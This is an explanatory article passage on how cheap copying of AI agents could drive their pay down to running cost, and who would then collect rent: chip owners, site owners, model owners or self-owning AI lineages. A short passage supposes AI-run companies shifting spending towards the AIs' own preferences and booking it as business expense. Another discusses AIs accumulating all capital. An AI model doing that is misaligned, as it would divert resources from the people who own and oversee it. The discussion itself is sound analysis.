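# Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents and the distribution of power

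## What copying changes, and what it means for power to be concentrated

Malthusian competition among copyable AI agents is a possible economic future in which programs that can do people's work multiply until a typical copy earns only what it costs to run. An AI agent is a program, built on a trained model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Its running cost is the price of the hardware, energy and bandwidth that keep one copy operating, which corresponds to a human worker's subsistence. The idea applies an old theory about population and wages to software, which, unlike a person, can be copied exactly by anyone with the file and a machine to run it on. Writers disagree about whether such competition would leave power spread over many groups of copies or concentrate it in whichever group grew fastest.

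The theory of wages comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, the English economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Suppose a better plough raises a village's harvest. Wages rise above what a family needs to live, more children survive, and twenty years later more labourers work the same fields. Each extra labourer adds less to the harvest than the one before, so wages fall until families just replace themselves. The village ends up with more people, each about as poor as their grandparents. This happens because population responds to income, while something that production needs (here, land) does not grow along with the population.

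Over the last two centuries, average incomes rose anyway because the world economy grew faster than the population. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed this to two limits on population growth. Most people do not want as many children as they could support. Human reproduction is also slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature.

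Software has no such brakes of its own. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and copying it takes only as long as moving the file. The copy has everything the original learned, so it needs no childhood or schooling. Bostrom wrote that a population of digital copies of human minds could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a thousand copies would take ten days to fill hardware with room for a million. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as people add hardware and make it run copies more efficiently. Factories can make more chips, whereas farmland is limited, so the limit on copies can rise. It has been rising quickly, though far more slowly than a file can be copied. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

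Much of the older literature concerns emulations, or "ems", which are programs that reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Bostrom calls them uploads and describes making one by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, reconstructing the neurons and their connections from the images, and running the resulting map on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and language-model agents have become the first copyable workers instead. This matters for Malthus's mechanism because an em would begin with a person's wishes, perhaps including a wish to keep its earnings and spend them on more copies of itself. A commercial agent starts out as a company's product, and the company decides whether another copy is worth the hardware.

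For both kinds of worker, a lineage means all the copies and modified descendants of one original. An em's lineage would be every copy of one person, however different the copies had become. A language model's lineage includes the versions that other people have retrained for their own purposes.

The economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) opened the modern discussion by arguing that free copying would push the pay of uploads down towards the cost of running them. Bostrom drew on Hanson's economics in his 2004 paper to consider what selection among such beings would do in the long run. He wanted to undermine the assumption that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, not to make a forecast. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that copies of one upload might form superorganisms, groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Bostrom returned to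 the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on worlds in which no single AI or project takes over.

The debate often uses two terms from Bostrom's work. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could keep selection among copies in check. Both terms describe the number of independent powers, not the number of kinds of AI. If ten rival states used copies of the same model in their ministries, the world would stay multipolar as long as each state commanded its own copies. A singleton could also run thousands of unrelated models.

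### Design, ownership and control

A claim that AI will "concentrate power" can mean at least three things: that most copies descend from one model (design), that a few people or firms receive what the copies produce (ownership), or that a few people or firms can command or stop the copies (control). Each can be concentrated without the others, and the AI industry already has examples of this.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They counted derivatives, the adapted versions that outside developers make from a published model and upload. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the basis for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share based on Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% and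 then fell to 11%.

One family of designs thus nearly dominates this field, while the copies still belong to many different owners. A firm that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines keeps what the copies earn. Alibaba cannot recall the file, so the firm also decides when to switch the copies off. Alibaba's influence comes from the original training, which shaped how all these descendants behave.

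The pattern is reversed in the data centres, where a few companies own most of the machines and many designs run on them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models among those that the big clouds offer to customers. The chip owners collect rent (income from owning something scarce) whichever lineage is growing. That rent is only part of what the copies produce, since the model's developer and the paying customer also take shares, but it goes to very few companies.

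Most commercial arrangements fall somewhere between these two. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that when a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Copies run this way may use computing power equal to about a quarter of what OpenAI rents for itself. Anthropic has agreed to run copies on hardware owned by a competitor, xAI. It will rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

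### Counting lineages

A simple head count is a poor measure of how fragmented a population is. Two lineages might each have half the copies, or one might have nearly all of them, and the count is two either way. The effective number of lineages corrects for this by weighting each lineage by its size. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the shares of the population, which add up to 1. Then

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

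With four equal lineages, each share is 0.25 and each square is 0.0625. The squares add up to 0.25, and one divided by 0.25 gives an effective number of 4, the same as the actual number of lineages. With two lineages at 93% and 7%, the squares are 0.8649 and 0.0049, which add up to 0.8698. The effective number is about 1.15, so the population is close to having only one lineage. Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament. Economists use the sum of squares itself, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

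The same formula works for owners and for controllers. If four equal lineages all run on one company's machines, at that company's discretion, the effective number of lineages is 4 but the effective number of controllers is 1.

The answer also depends a lot on what one counts as the population. Qwen's 69% of new derivatives alone contributes 0.476 to the sum of squares, so the effective number of model families by that measure cannot exceed 2.1. But a derivative is an upload, and some uploads have far more users than others. Lambert and Brand also report how much text each developer's open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. DeepSeek led there in January 2026 with 31.1% and Xiaomi followed with 27.2%, which puts the effective number of developers between 3.2 and 5.9. A lead in this market can evidently disappear within a year,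 since Meta held 37.4% in January 2025 and had dropped out of the figures by January 2026, though they cover only the ten most used open models each month.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 851,000 models of all kinds on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the developer with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models so that they cost less to run. It had 16.4% of downloads, while Qwen's own account had 4.6%. For some analyses, the paper instead credits each download to the base model that the downloaded version descends from, which is the right method for studying lineages. By its measures, concentration fell steeply after 2022, as hobbyists and online communities began to adapt image generators, and rose again in 2025.

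A group's shrinking share also doesn't show whether the group is dying out. Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive without losing members while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. The effective number falls towards 1 in both cases. Bostrom regarded the second case as a disaster too, because of everything the group might have done with the resources that went to others.

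### The copies running in 2026

None of this is Malthusian competition yet, because people still decide how many copies run, through the chips they order, the prices they set and the bills they pay. Companies own and run nearly all the copies that do paid work. An AI agent draws no wage and cannot save up for a second copy of itself. It may start further sessions during a job, but only within a budget that a person has approved. In Malthus's village, families linked workers' income to the number of workers. For AI agents, companies provide that link, because an operator has a reason to start another copy when an existing one brings in more than it costs.

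The number of copies that could run is already large. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates it from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production of AI chips. The paper converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of chips, then multiplies by the number of agents one chip can serve at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. For the most capable models, the result is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents, as reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model. Because agents work nights and weekends, 33 to 171 million of them would work as many hours per week as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

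These figures describe capacity, and fewer agents will be at work. Delays in building data centres could delay the use of the chips, and companies also need chips for training and research. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or there will be a glut of agents.

An earlier estimate shows how uncertain such numbers are. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could field on tasks its models could already do. It estimated that the models generated about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at an ordinary pace for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure OpenAI's output would be equivalent to that of 80 million workers. Measured by the tokens GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known length, the same output was equivalent to that of between 2.4 and 24 million workers.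 Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

There is no agreed definition of a single AI individual. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts these as a hundred "digital minds" because he goes by the roles that users see, though someone counting models would count only one. He expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. For questions about wages, the running session is a more useful unit because each session uses hardware that somebody has to pay for.

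## How free copying pushes AI pay down to running cost

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out where wages would settle if workers, rather than companies, decided whether to make another copy.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start from scratch while she kept her job, her spouse and her possessions. Hanson supposes that she agrees if the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still find life worthwhile, so a lack of savings does not stop the copying. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which lowers their wage. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. By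 then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her.

Her minimum might be well above the cost of hardware, for instance if she thinks no one should have to live without holidays. Hanson calls this a values limit. At a subsistence limit, an upload paid any less would become too unproductive to earn even that lower income. He expects selection to move wages from the values limit towards subsistence. As pay falls, only people who are content with little keep copying themselves, and their copies share that attitude far more reliably than children share their parents' attitudes. Lenders speed this up by looking for the candidates most likely to repay.

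Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though. A lineage that made copies just because it liked having them would grow quickly at first but later fall behind lineages that spent their money on whatever raised their future earnings, including leisure if it paid for itself.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) puts the resulting wage "near the full cost of the computer hardware needed to run em brains". It explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Most of the extra pay for talent disappears too, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. If employers today hire fewer lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors, ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

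### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI agent review contracts. Customers pay $32 for an hour of one copy's work, and the hardware for one copy rents for $2 an hour. Each time the number of copies quadruples, the price of their work halves because customers have already sent in the contracts they most wanted reviewed, and the hardware rent doubles because operators are bidding for a limited stock of chips.

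| Copies | Earnings per hour | Hardware rent per hour | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $32 | $2 | $30 |
| 4,000 | $16 | $4 | $12 |
| 16,000 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| 64,000 | $4 | $16 | −$12 |

With 1,000 copies running, anyone who starts another makes almost $30 an hour from it. With 64,000, operators lose money and switch copies off. The number settles at 16,000, where a copy earns exactly what its hardware costs. Customers then pay a quarter of what they paid when there were 1,000 copies, and chip owners collect four times as much rent per copy.

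If factories could make more chips at the same cost, the rent would stay at $2. Copies would then multiply until an hour of their work also sold for $2, which would take 256,000 copies. Economists call this an elastic supply of hardware, and it makes the workers more numerous and cheaper. A hardware shortage keeps pay higher, but the copies gain nothing because all of the higher pay goes on rent. The real chip supply lies between these cases because companies can't build a chip factory in a month but can build many in a decade.

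In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives a wage formula with three parts. The first is the cost of renting and running the hardware. The second is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If training costs $1 million, each copy must earn back $100,000 if there are ten copies, but only $1 if there are a million. The third is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Without it, nobody would pay to train a rival, since the wage would fall to running cost as soon as the rival was ready.

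Running cost can fall if workers spend less of their time resting. An em that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that rests for the other sixteen. Hanson therefore predicted that most em workers would be short-lived copies. AI agents already work much like this, since a session can end when the job is done.

### Why growth does not raise pay for long

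Suppose economic growth raises demand for contract review, so that customers will pay twice as much as before for any given amount. With hardware at $2 an hour, the number of copies rises from 256,000 to about a million, and each again earns $2 an hour.

Economic growth could keep pay above running cost only if it stayed ahead of copying, as it stayed ahead of human births over the last two centuries. Bostrom argued that it could not do so indefinitely, because a population of copies can grow exponentially while resources cannot, even if a civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light. The volume it has reached after t years is proportional to t³, so that volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century but 0.3% a year after a thousand years. A population growing at 1% a year would be growing faster than its resources from year 300 onwards, and copies could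 multiply far faster than that. Bostrom concluded that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, while letting uploads copy themselves freely, would very quickly go bankrupt.

Bostrom's comparison leaves out better technology, which could get more out of the same resources. But efficiency has limits too. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett calculated that productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

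Neither calculation gives a date, and for now the supply of hardware limits the number of copies. The speed of copying still matters because whenever new chips could earn more than they cost, a copy can run on them without any wait for workers.

### What happens when people restrict copying

Hanson argues that a few willing copiers are enough to push pay down. Most people would probably refuse to make copies of themselves to work for a pittance, but their refusal hardly changes the wage. Suppose 100 originals could review contracts and 90 of them refuse to let a copy work for less than $16 an hour. The other ten can supply all the copies that customers will pay for, so pay still falls close to $2 and the 90 lose the work. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing copiers that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high.

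A standard economic model of competition among a few sellers, due to Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how many that might take. Suppose each lineage decides as a unit how many copies to run, taking its rivals' numbers as given. If hardware costs $2 an hour and demand is as in the example, then with n equal lineages

price = $2 / (1 − 1/(2n))

A single lineage would run 64,000 copies and charge $4. Two lineages would bring the price down to $2.67, three to $2.40 and ten to $2.11. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a blog review of Hanson's book, Bayesian Investor asked whether wages "somewhat close to subsistence" would be 1% or 50% above it, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%. In the example, pay is 33% above running cost with two lineages, and it takes fifty to bring it within about 1%. Pay therefore depends heavily on how many lineages set their numbers of copies independently. Hanson suggested in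 1994 that some families of copies would centralise these decisions to control prices.

A company that keeps its model's weights secret is in the same position as a lineage with central control. If it has no close rival, it charges $4 for an hour of work that costs $2 to produce, and it runs a quarter as many copies as free copying would allow. An em in charge of its own lineage could keep that markup, but with a commercial AI agent the markup goes to the company. Restricting copying then raises the price to customers, while the copies still receive nothing beyond their hardware. A markup may also be necessary for the model to exist, because someone has to pay for training it.

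Publishing a model's weights removes this control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run copies and undercut a host that charges too much. It also limits what owners of secret models can charge. If an open model does the same job for $2.50 an hour, including the cost of extra checking, nobody will pay $4 for the secret one. The owner can charge more only for work the open model does worse.

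The hardware market has to be competitive as well. A company that owned all the chips could hold some back and charge $4 an hour for hardware that cost $2 to provide. Each copy would still earn only its running cost, but that cost would include the chip owner's markup.

Governments could restrict copying too, or set a minimum wage for copies. Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage could keep pay up, but places that adopted one might lose business to places that didn't. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eager businesspeople would be to run hidden copies to avoid paying it.

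### Tasks that still need people

Now suppose the law requires a qualified person to check every contract. There are 1,000 such people, and each can keep up with four copies, so only 4,000 copies can work at once. Customers pay $16 for each hour of a copy's checked work. Operators competing for those 4,000 places undercut each other until a copy earns only its running cost of $2 an hour. The other $14 goes to the checker, who makes $56 an hour from four copies. AI pay falls as far as before, but the people whose work the AI cannot do gain from it.

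Their gain lasts only until an AI can check contracts too. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes the same sequence for a whole economy. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes people more valuable in the remaining jobs, so human wages rise as computers become more productive. Once computers do most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh this benefit, and wages can fall.

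### What happens to human wages

A person who does the same work as a copy cannot charge more for it than the copy costs to run. If a copy costs $2 an hour and does as much work as ten people, a person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, builds a model of a whole economy in which this can happen. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume things, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats the two symmetrically. Both absorb resources, supply labour and multiply at a rate that depends on what they absorb, so a family's food and a data centre's electricity play the same role. Subsistence is the amount at which a population just maintains its size. In the simplest version of the model, output is

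Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Here T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Adding the two kinds of labour together makes them perfect substitutes.

In a world without machines, where humans own the land and are as numerous as it can support, average output per person equals human subsistence. An extra worker adds less than the average because land accounts for part of output and the amount of land is fixed. If land's share is 20%, an extra worker adds 80% of the average. Humans therefore gain by keeping a machine only if it produces more than 1.25 times as much as a person for each unit of resources spent on its upkeep. A machine above that threshold produces a surplus that can support more people, while one below it uses more than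 it adds and leaves less for humans.

Whether people get that surplus depends on who owns what. In the arrangement that supports the most people, each machine receives only its upkeep, while people receive their wages and all the income from land. Korinek notes that one could describe the machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines own the land and people have only their wages.

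As machine productivity keeps rising, the human wage and the human population shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that AIs have no property rights, so humans keep the arrangement that suits them best. The second is that AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into human goods. The third is that human labour is essential to something AIs need. In the simple version of the model, human wages keep falling even when people own everything, but people can live on the income from their land and machines.

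Barnett reaches a similar conclusion about wages with a more conventional model. Output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, would enormously increase L. If capital grew just as fast and a + b equalled 1, the wage would stay the same. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, a + b is less than 1. At 0.9, each doubling of both labour and capital lowers the wage by about 7%, and ten doublings halve it.

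Better technology raises A and can more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives, partly because AGIs would speed up research. He expects them to fall when innovation slows near its physical limits. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below human subsistence, because workers would starve and become scarce. With AGIs doing the work, wages can fall to what an AGI needs to keep running, which may be much less than a person needs. AGIs could also bid up the price of land until a day's wages no longer bought a day's food.

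Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad compared with AIs. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that people can gain from trade, and sets no lower limit on their wages. He guesses a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't predict starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

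The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation need not lower wages. If land and other natural resources are not a serious constraint, adding robots is like adding people, because equipment accumulates along with the workforce and each worker has as much to work with as before. In his view, a robot that could do someone's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity would not necessarily undercut their wage, since a kilowatt-hour that could do so much would be valuable and power plant owners would charge accordingly. Similarly, in one row of the table above, scarce hardware raises the copies' running cost to $8, and a person competing with them could earn four times as much as when hardware cost $2.

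Trammell agrees that wages would fall if natural resources limited production and robots were close enough substitutes for people. Barnett replied in the comments on Trammell's post that these are almost exactly the conditions in his own essay, and that he finds them fairly plausible in the long run. It is still unclear how soon land, energy or some other fixed resource would become a serious constraint. Natural resources receive a small share of output today, so Trammell thinks they hold wages down only weakly while the economy stays near current conditions. That small share supports his view for the near future, but it is little evidence about an economy with thousands of times as many workers.

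Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land, and told Barnett that this case matters too. If production by robots alone improves faster than production that combines people and equipment, investors move equipment to the robots. Human workers then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall.

### Prices and margins in 2026

AI work currently sells for far less than the human work it replaces. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the job took about three and a half months and cost around $120,000 in tokens, plus roughly three weeks of work by Stephen Toub, the engineer who led it. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.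 Five engineers paid $200,000 a year each would have cost $1 million to $2 million over that time.

That comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than it should, because the token bill doesn't cover the time of Toub's teammates. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that they reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs.

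Anthropic (2026) reports a similar saving from its rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, while the company says a million-line migration used to cost $3 million to $4 million. Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so it has an interest in the comparison. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program serves as a specification and its tests can check the new one.

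In both cases the price was around a tenth or less of the likely cost of human labour, so most of the saving went to the buyer, as we would expect if competition set the price rather than the work's value to the customer. Low prices also create work that nobody would have paid for before, which Hanson's argument requires for copies to keep multiplying. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

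Token prices may be much higher than running cost, however. Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus has a headline margin of 85%, which Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents as an answer to people who doubt the business. If that is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers, customers pay about $6.70 for every dollar of running cost. The tokens for the Bun rewrite would then have cost only about $25,000 to produce.

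Little of such a markup would be profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Operating margins are normally calculated after research and staff costs are also subtracted, so the markup and the margin are compatible if most of the markup pays for developing models. Hanson similarly expected sellers of trained uploads to charge well above the cost of an extra copy.

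Open-weight models could squeeze these margins. By Li and Bye's estimates, the hardware for one session of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs between about a tenth and a sixtieth as much as for one session of the most capable models. An 85% margin, if it does measure price against running cost, suggests that many customers do not yet see the cheaper models as close substitutes. Quality seems to matter a good deal to them. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to dissatisfaction with several of its models and to a strong competing model from OpenAI.

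A fall in demand could push prices down even without a cheaper rival. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them gains from running another copy at any price above the additional cost, which is mainly electricity if the contract does not already cover it. In a glut, AI work could therefore sell for less than the full cost of its hardware until the contracts ran out or demand recovered.

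## Who receives the surplus when AI workers earn only their running cost

When copies earn only their running cost, the rest of the value of their work goes to someone else. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used farming to explain who receives this kind of surplus. Suppose a labourer can grow 100 bushels of wheat a year on the best land, 80 on middling land and 60 on poor land. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it and a labourer can keep all 100 bushels. Once it is full, newcomers have to farm the middling land and grow 80. They would accept the same 80 bushels to work on the best land, so labourers there can't demand more, and the landlord gets the other 20. When farming spreads to the poor land, labourers everywhere earn 60, and landlords collect 40 bushels per labourer on the best land and 20 on the middling land.

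This version leaves out the profits of the farmers who hire the labourers, but it shows Ricardo's main point. The landlords gain because the number of workers has grown and the amount of good land has not, even though they have done nothing to improve the harvest. The same reasoning applies to anything production needs that nobody can quickly make more of. For AI workers, that could be chips, sites with cheap electricity, or the weights of a superior model.

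### A small economy

Suppose AI copies do all the work in an economy, and customers spend $24,000 an hour on it whatever the price. There are 3,000 chips, each running one copy, and replacing worn-out chips costs $1 per chip per hour. Copies can run in three places:

- beside a dam, with room for 1,000 copies and electricity that costs $1 an hour per copy to generate
- on a gas field, with room for 2,500 copies at $2
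- in a desert, with unlimited room at $4

Many owners in each place compete for tenants. The company with the best model charges a licence fee of $1 an hour per copy, because the best free model does work worth $1 an hour less.

With 3,000 copies, an hour of work sells for $8. The gas field has spare capacity, so a place there rents for $2, the cost of its electricity. A place at the dam also rents for $2, but its electricity costs $1, so the owner keeps the other $1. After paying $2 for power and the $1 licence fee, operators have $5 left, and they bid against each other until they pay all of it for the chip.

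| Per hour | Chips scarce | Chips plentiful | Free model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Price of an hour's work | $8 | $6 | $5 |
| Cost of generating electricity | $5,000 | $8,000 | $11,200 |
| Cost of replacing chips | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,800 |
| Rent to chip owners | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Rent to site owners | $1,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Licence fees | $3,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
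| Left for the copies | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

In the second column, factories have caught up with demand and anyone can have a chip for $1 an hour. Copies multiply until the last ones run in the desert, where power costs $4. Places at the dam and the gas field now rent for $4 too, so their owners take much of what the chip owners have lost. In the third column, the free model is as good as the best one, so the licence fee disappears and customers get the benefit through a lower price.

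Owners receive $16,000, two-thirds of everything customers spend, because generating the power and replacing the chips costs only $8,000 in total. Most of this rent is easy to miss because it is part of the copies' running cost. When chips are scarce, a copy's chip and power cost $7 an hour, and if all of that is counted as a cost, the only surplus left is the $3,000 in licence fees.

### How long each thing stays scarce

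Chips are scarce now because factories take years to build. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an Nvidia H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Better models had made an hour on the same chip more valuable. Trammell had just described a long trend in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months, because people run out of valuable uses for it so quickly. Patel suggested that the higher rental price might be the first break in that trend.

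However, chips are a poor long-term investment. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5–10% that economists used to assume for equipment in general. At that rate a chip keeps about a sixth of its value after five years, so its owner can stay rich only by continually buying new ones.

Land and energy sites last much longer, but they currently earn little. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres. Trammell and Patel think the owners' share may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. Similarly, the owners of the good sites in the table gain once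 copies have to use the desert.

Model weights are scarce only while their owner keeps them secret and stays ahead. Imas said that if open models remain six to nine months behind the best ones, everybody will have AGI within about that time of the first company getting it. He contrasted electricity companies, which supply something everyone needs but whose customers have received most of the benefit, with social media platforms, which have kept much of the gain. Trammell and Patel think AI developers are more likely to resemble the railways, which benefited their customers more than their owners.

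General capital, such as factories, robots and power stations, is different because people can keep making more of it. Its owners earn income because somebody has to save to pay for it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models an economy in which better AI raises the return on all capital, and raises the return on AI capital most. In the model, wages also rise, because AI makes human workers more productive overall. If robots could do everything that workers do, including building more robots, owners would no longer have to share the gain with workers, and most of the income would go to whoever had saved the most.

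### Whether AIs at subsistence can save

Some people find it reassuring that AI workers would earn only their running cost. An AI that spends its whole wage on renting hardware cannot save to buy land or shares, and its wishes have little effect on what the economy produces. Human owners would therefore be safer from being outbid by AI copies as competition among the copies became closer to perfect.

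Critics reply that the same argument would prove that companies can never grow, since competition pushes a company's revenue down towards its costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build lasting advantages. A lineage of AI copies could also accumulate money, even in a market where the typical copy earns only its running cost. Suppose most lineages pay $8 an hour for the hardware to do work that sells for $8, while one lineage does the same work with 5% less hardware. Each of its copies makes a profit of 40 cents an hour, so a thousand of them running all year make $3.5 million.

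Defenders of the argument accept that pay will not exactly equal running cost, but they expect it to be close. AIs' total savings may therefore be small at first, but they could still grow large, because savings compound and the lineages that save are the ones that can pay for more copies.

Another objection is that monkeys could have used the same reasoning to conclude that they had nothing to fear from people, because people would multiply until they were poor. The defenders answer that hardly any of the human economy exists to provide things for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still serve the people who owned it. So although subsistence pay keeps AIs poor, it protects people only if people own the things that earn rent.

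An AI could also get some of what it wants without saving. A company run by AIs could spend money on extra hardware or research that the AIs valued for its own sake, and count it as a business expense. The spending would shift production towards the AIs' preferences, and the company would pay no tax on it.

### Owned AIs and AIs that own themselves

Suppose the law now lets the copies in the small economy own themselves. They could be, in Korinek's phrase, "emancipated but broke", with every figure in the table unchanged. They would still need chips and places to run, and a copy that refused to pay the going rent would lose its place to another.

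Self-ownership matters when a lineage also owns something scarce. If the lineage with the best model owned its own weights, it would collect the $3,000 an hour in licence fees and could use the money to buy chips and land. Self-ownership also matters early on, before competition pushes pay down. In the contract-review example from the previous section, the first thousand copies made $30 an hour more than their hardware cost. A company that owned them would pay this profit to its shareholders or reinvest it, while a self-owning lineage could buy property with it.

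In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AIs to end up with all the capital if the law allows them to own any, because money that AIs managed for themselves would earn the best returns. Jan Kulveit argued in the comments under Trammell and Patel's essay that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that are hard to value. AIs would be better than people at telling which of them will matter, so the human share of capital would tend towards zero. A person could slow this by hiring an AI to invest for them, but the AI would then control money that the person still owned.

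### Whether the most patient owner ends up with everything

Ownership might also concentrate among people, even if AIs own nothing. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

The mechanism works through the interest rate. Suppose one household will save if it can earn more than 3% a year after depreciation, and another needs more than 5%. At a return of 4%, the patient household saves and the impatient one spends some of its wealth. As capital accumulates, its return falls, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers is fixed. At 3%, the patient household stops adding to its wealth, but the impatient one keeps spending until it has only its wages.

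Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that this is the only outcome that can persist unchanged, provided that households cannot borrow. If r is what a unit of capital earns, δ is the rate at which it wears out and ρ₁ is the impatience of the most patient household, then in that steady state

r − δ = ρ₁

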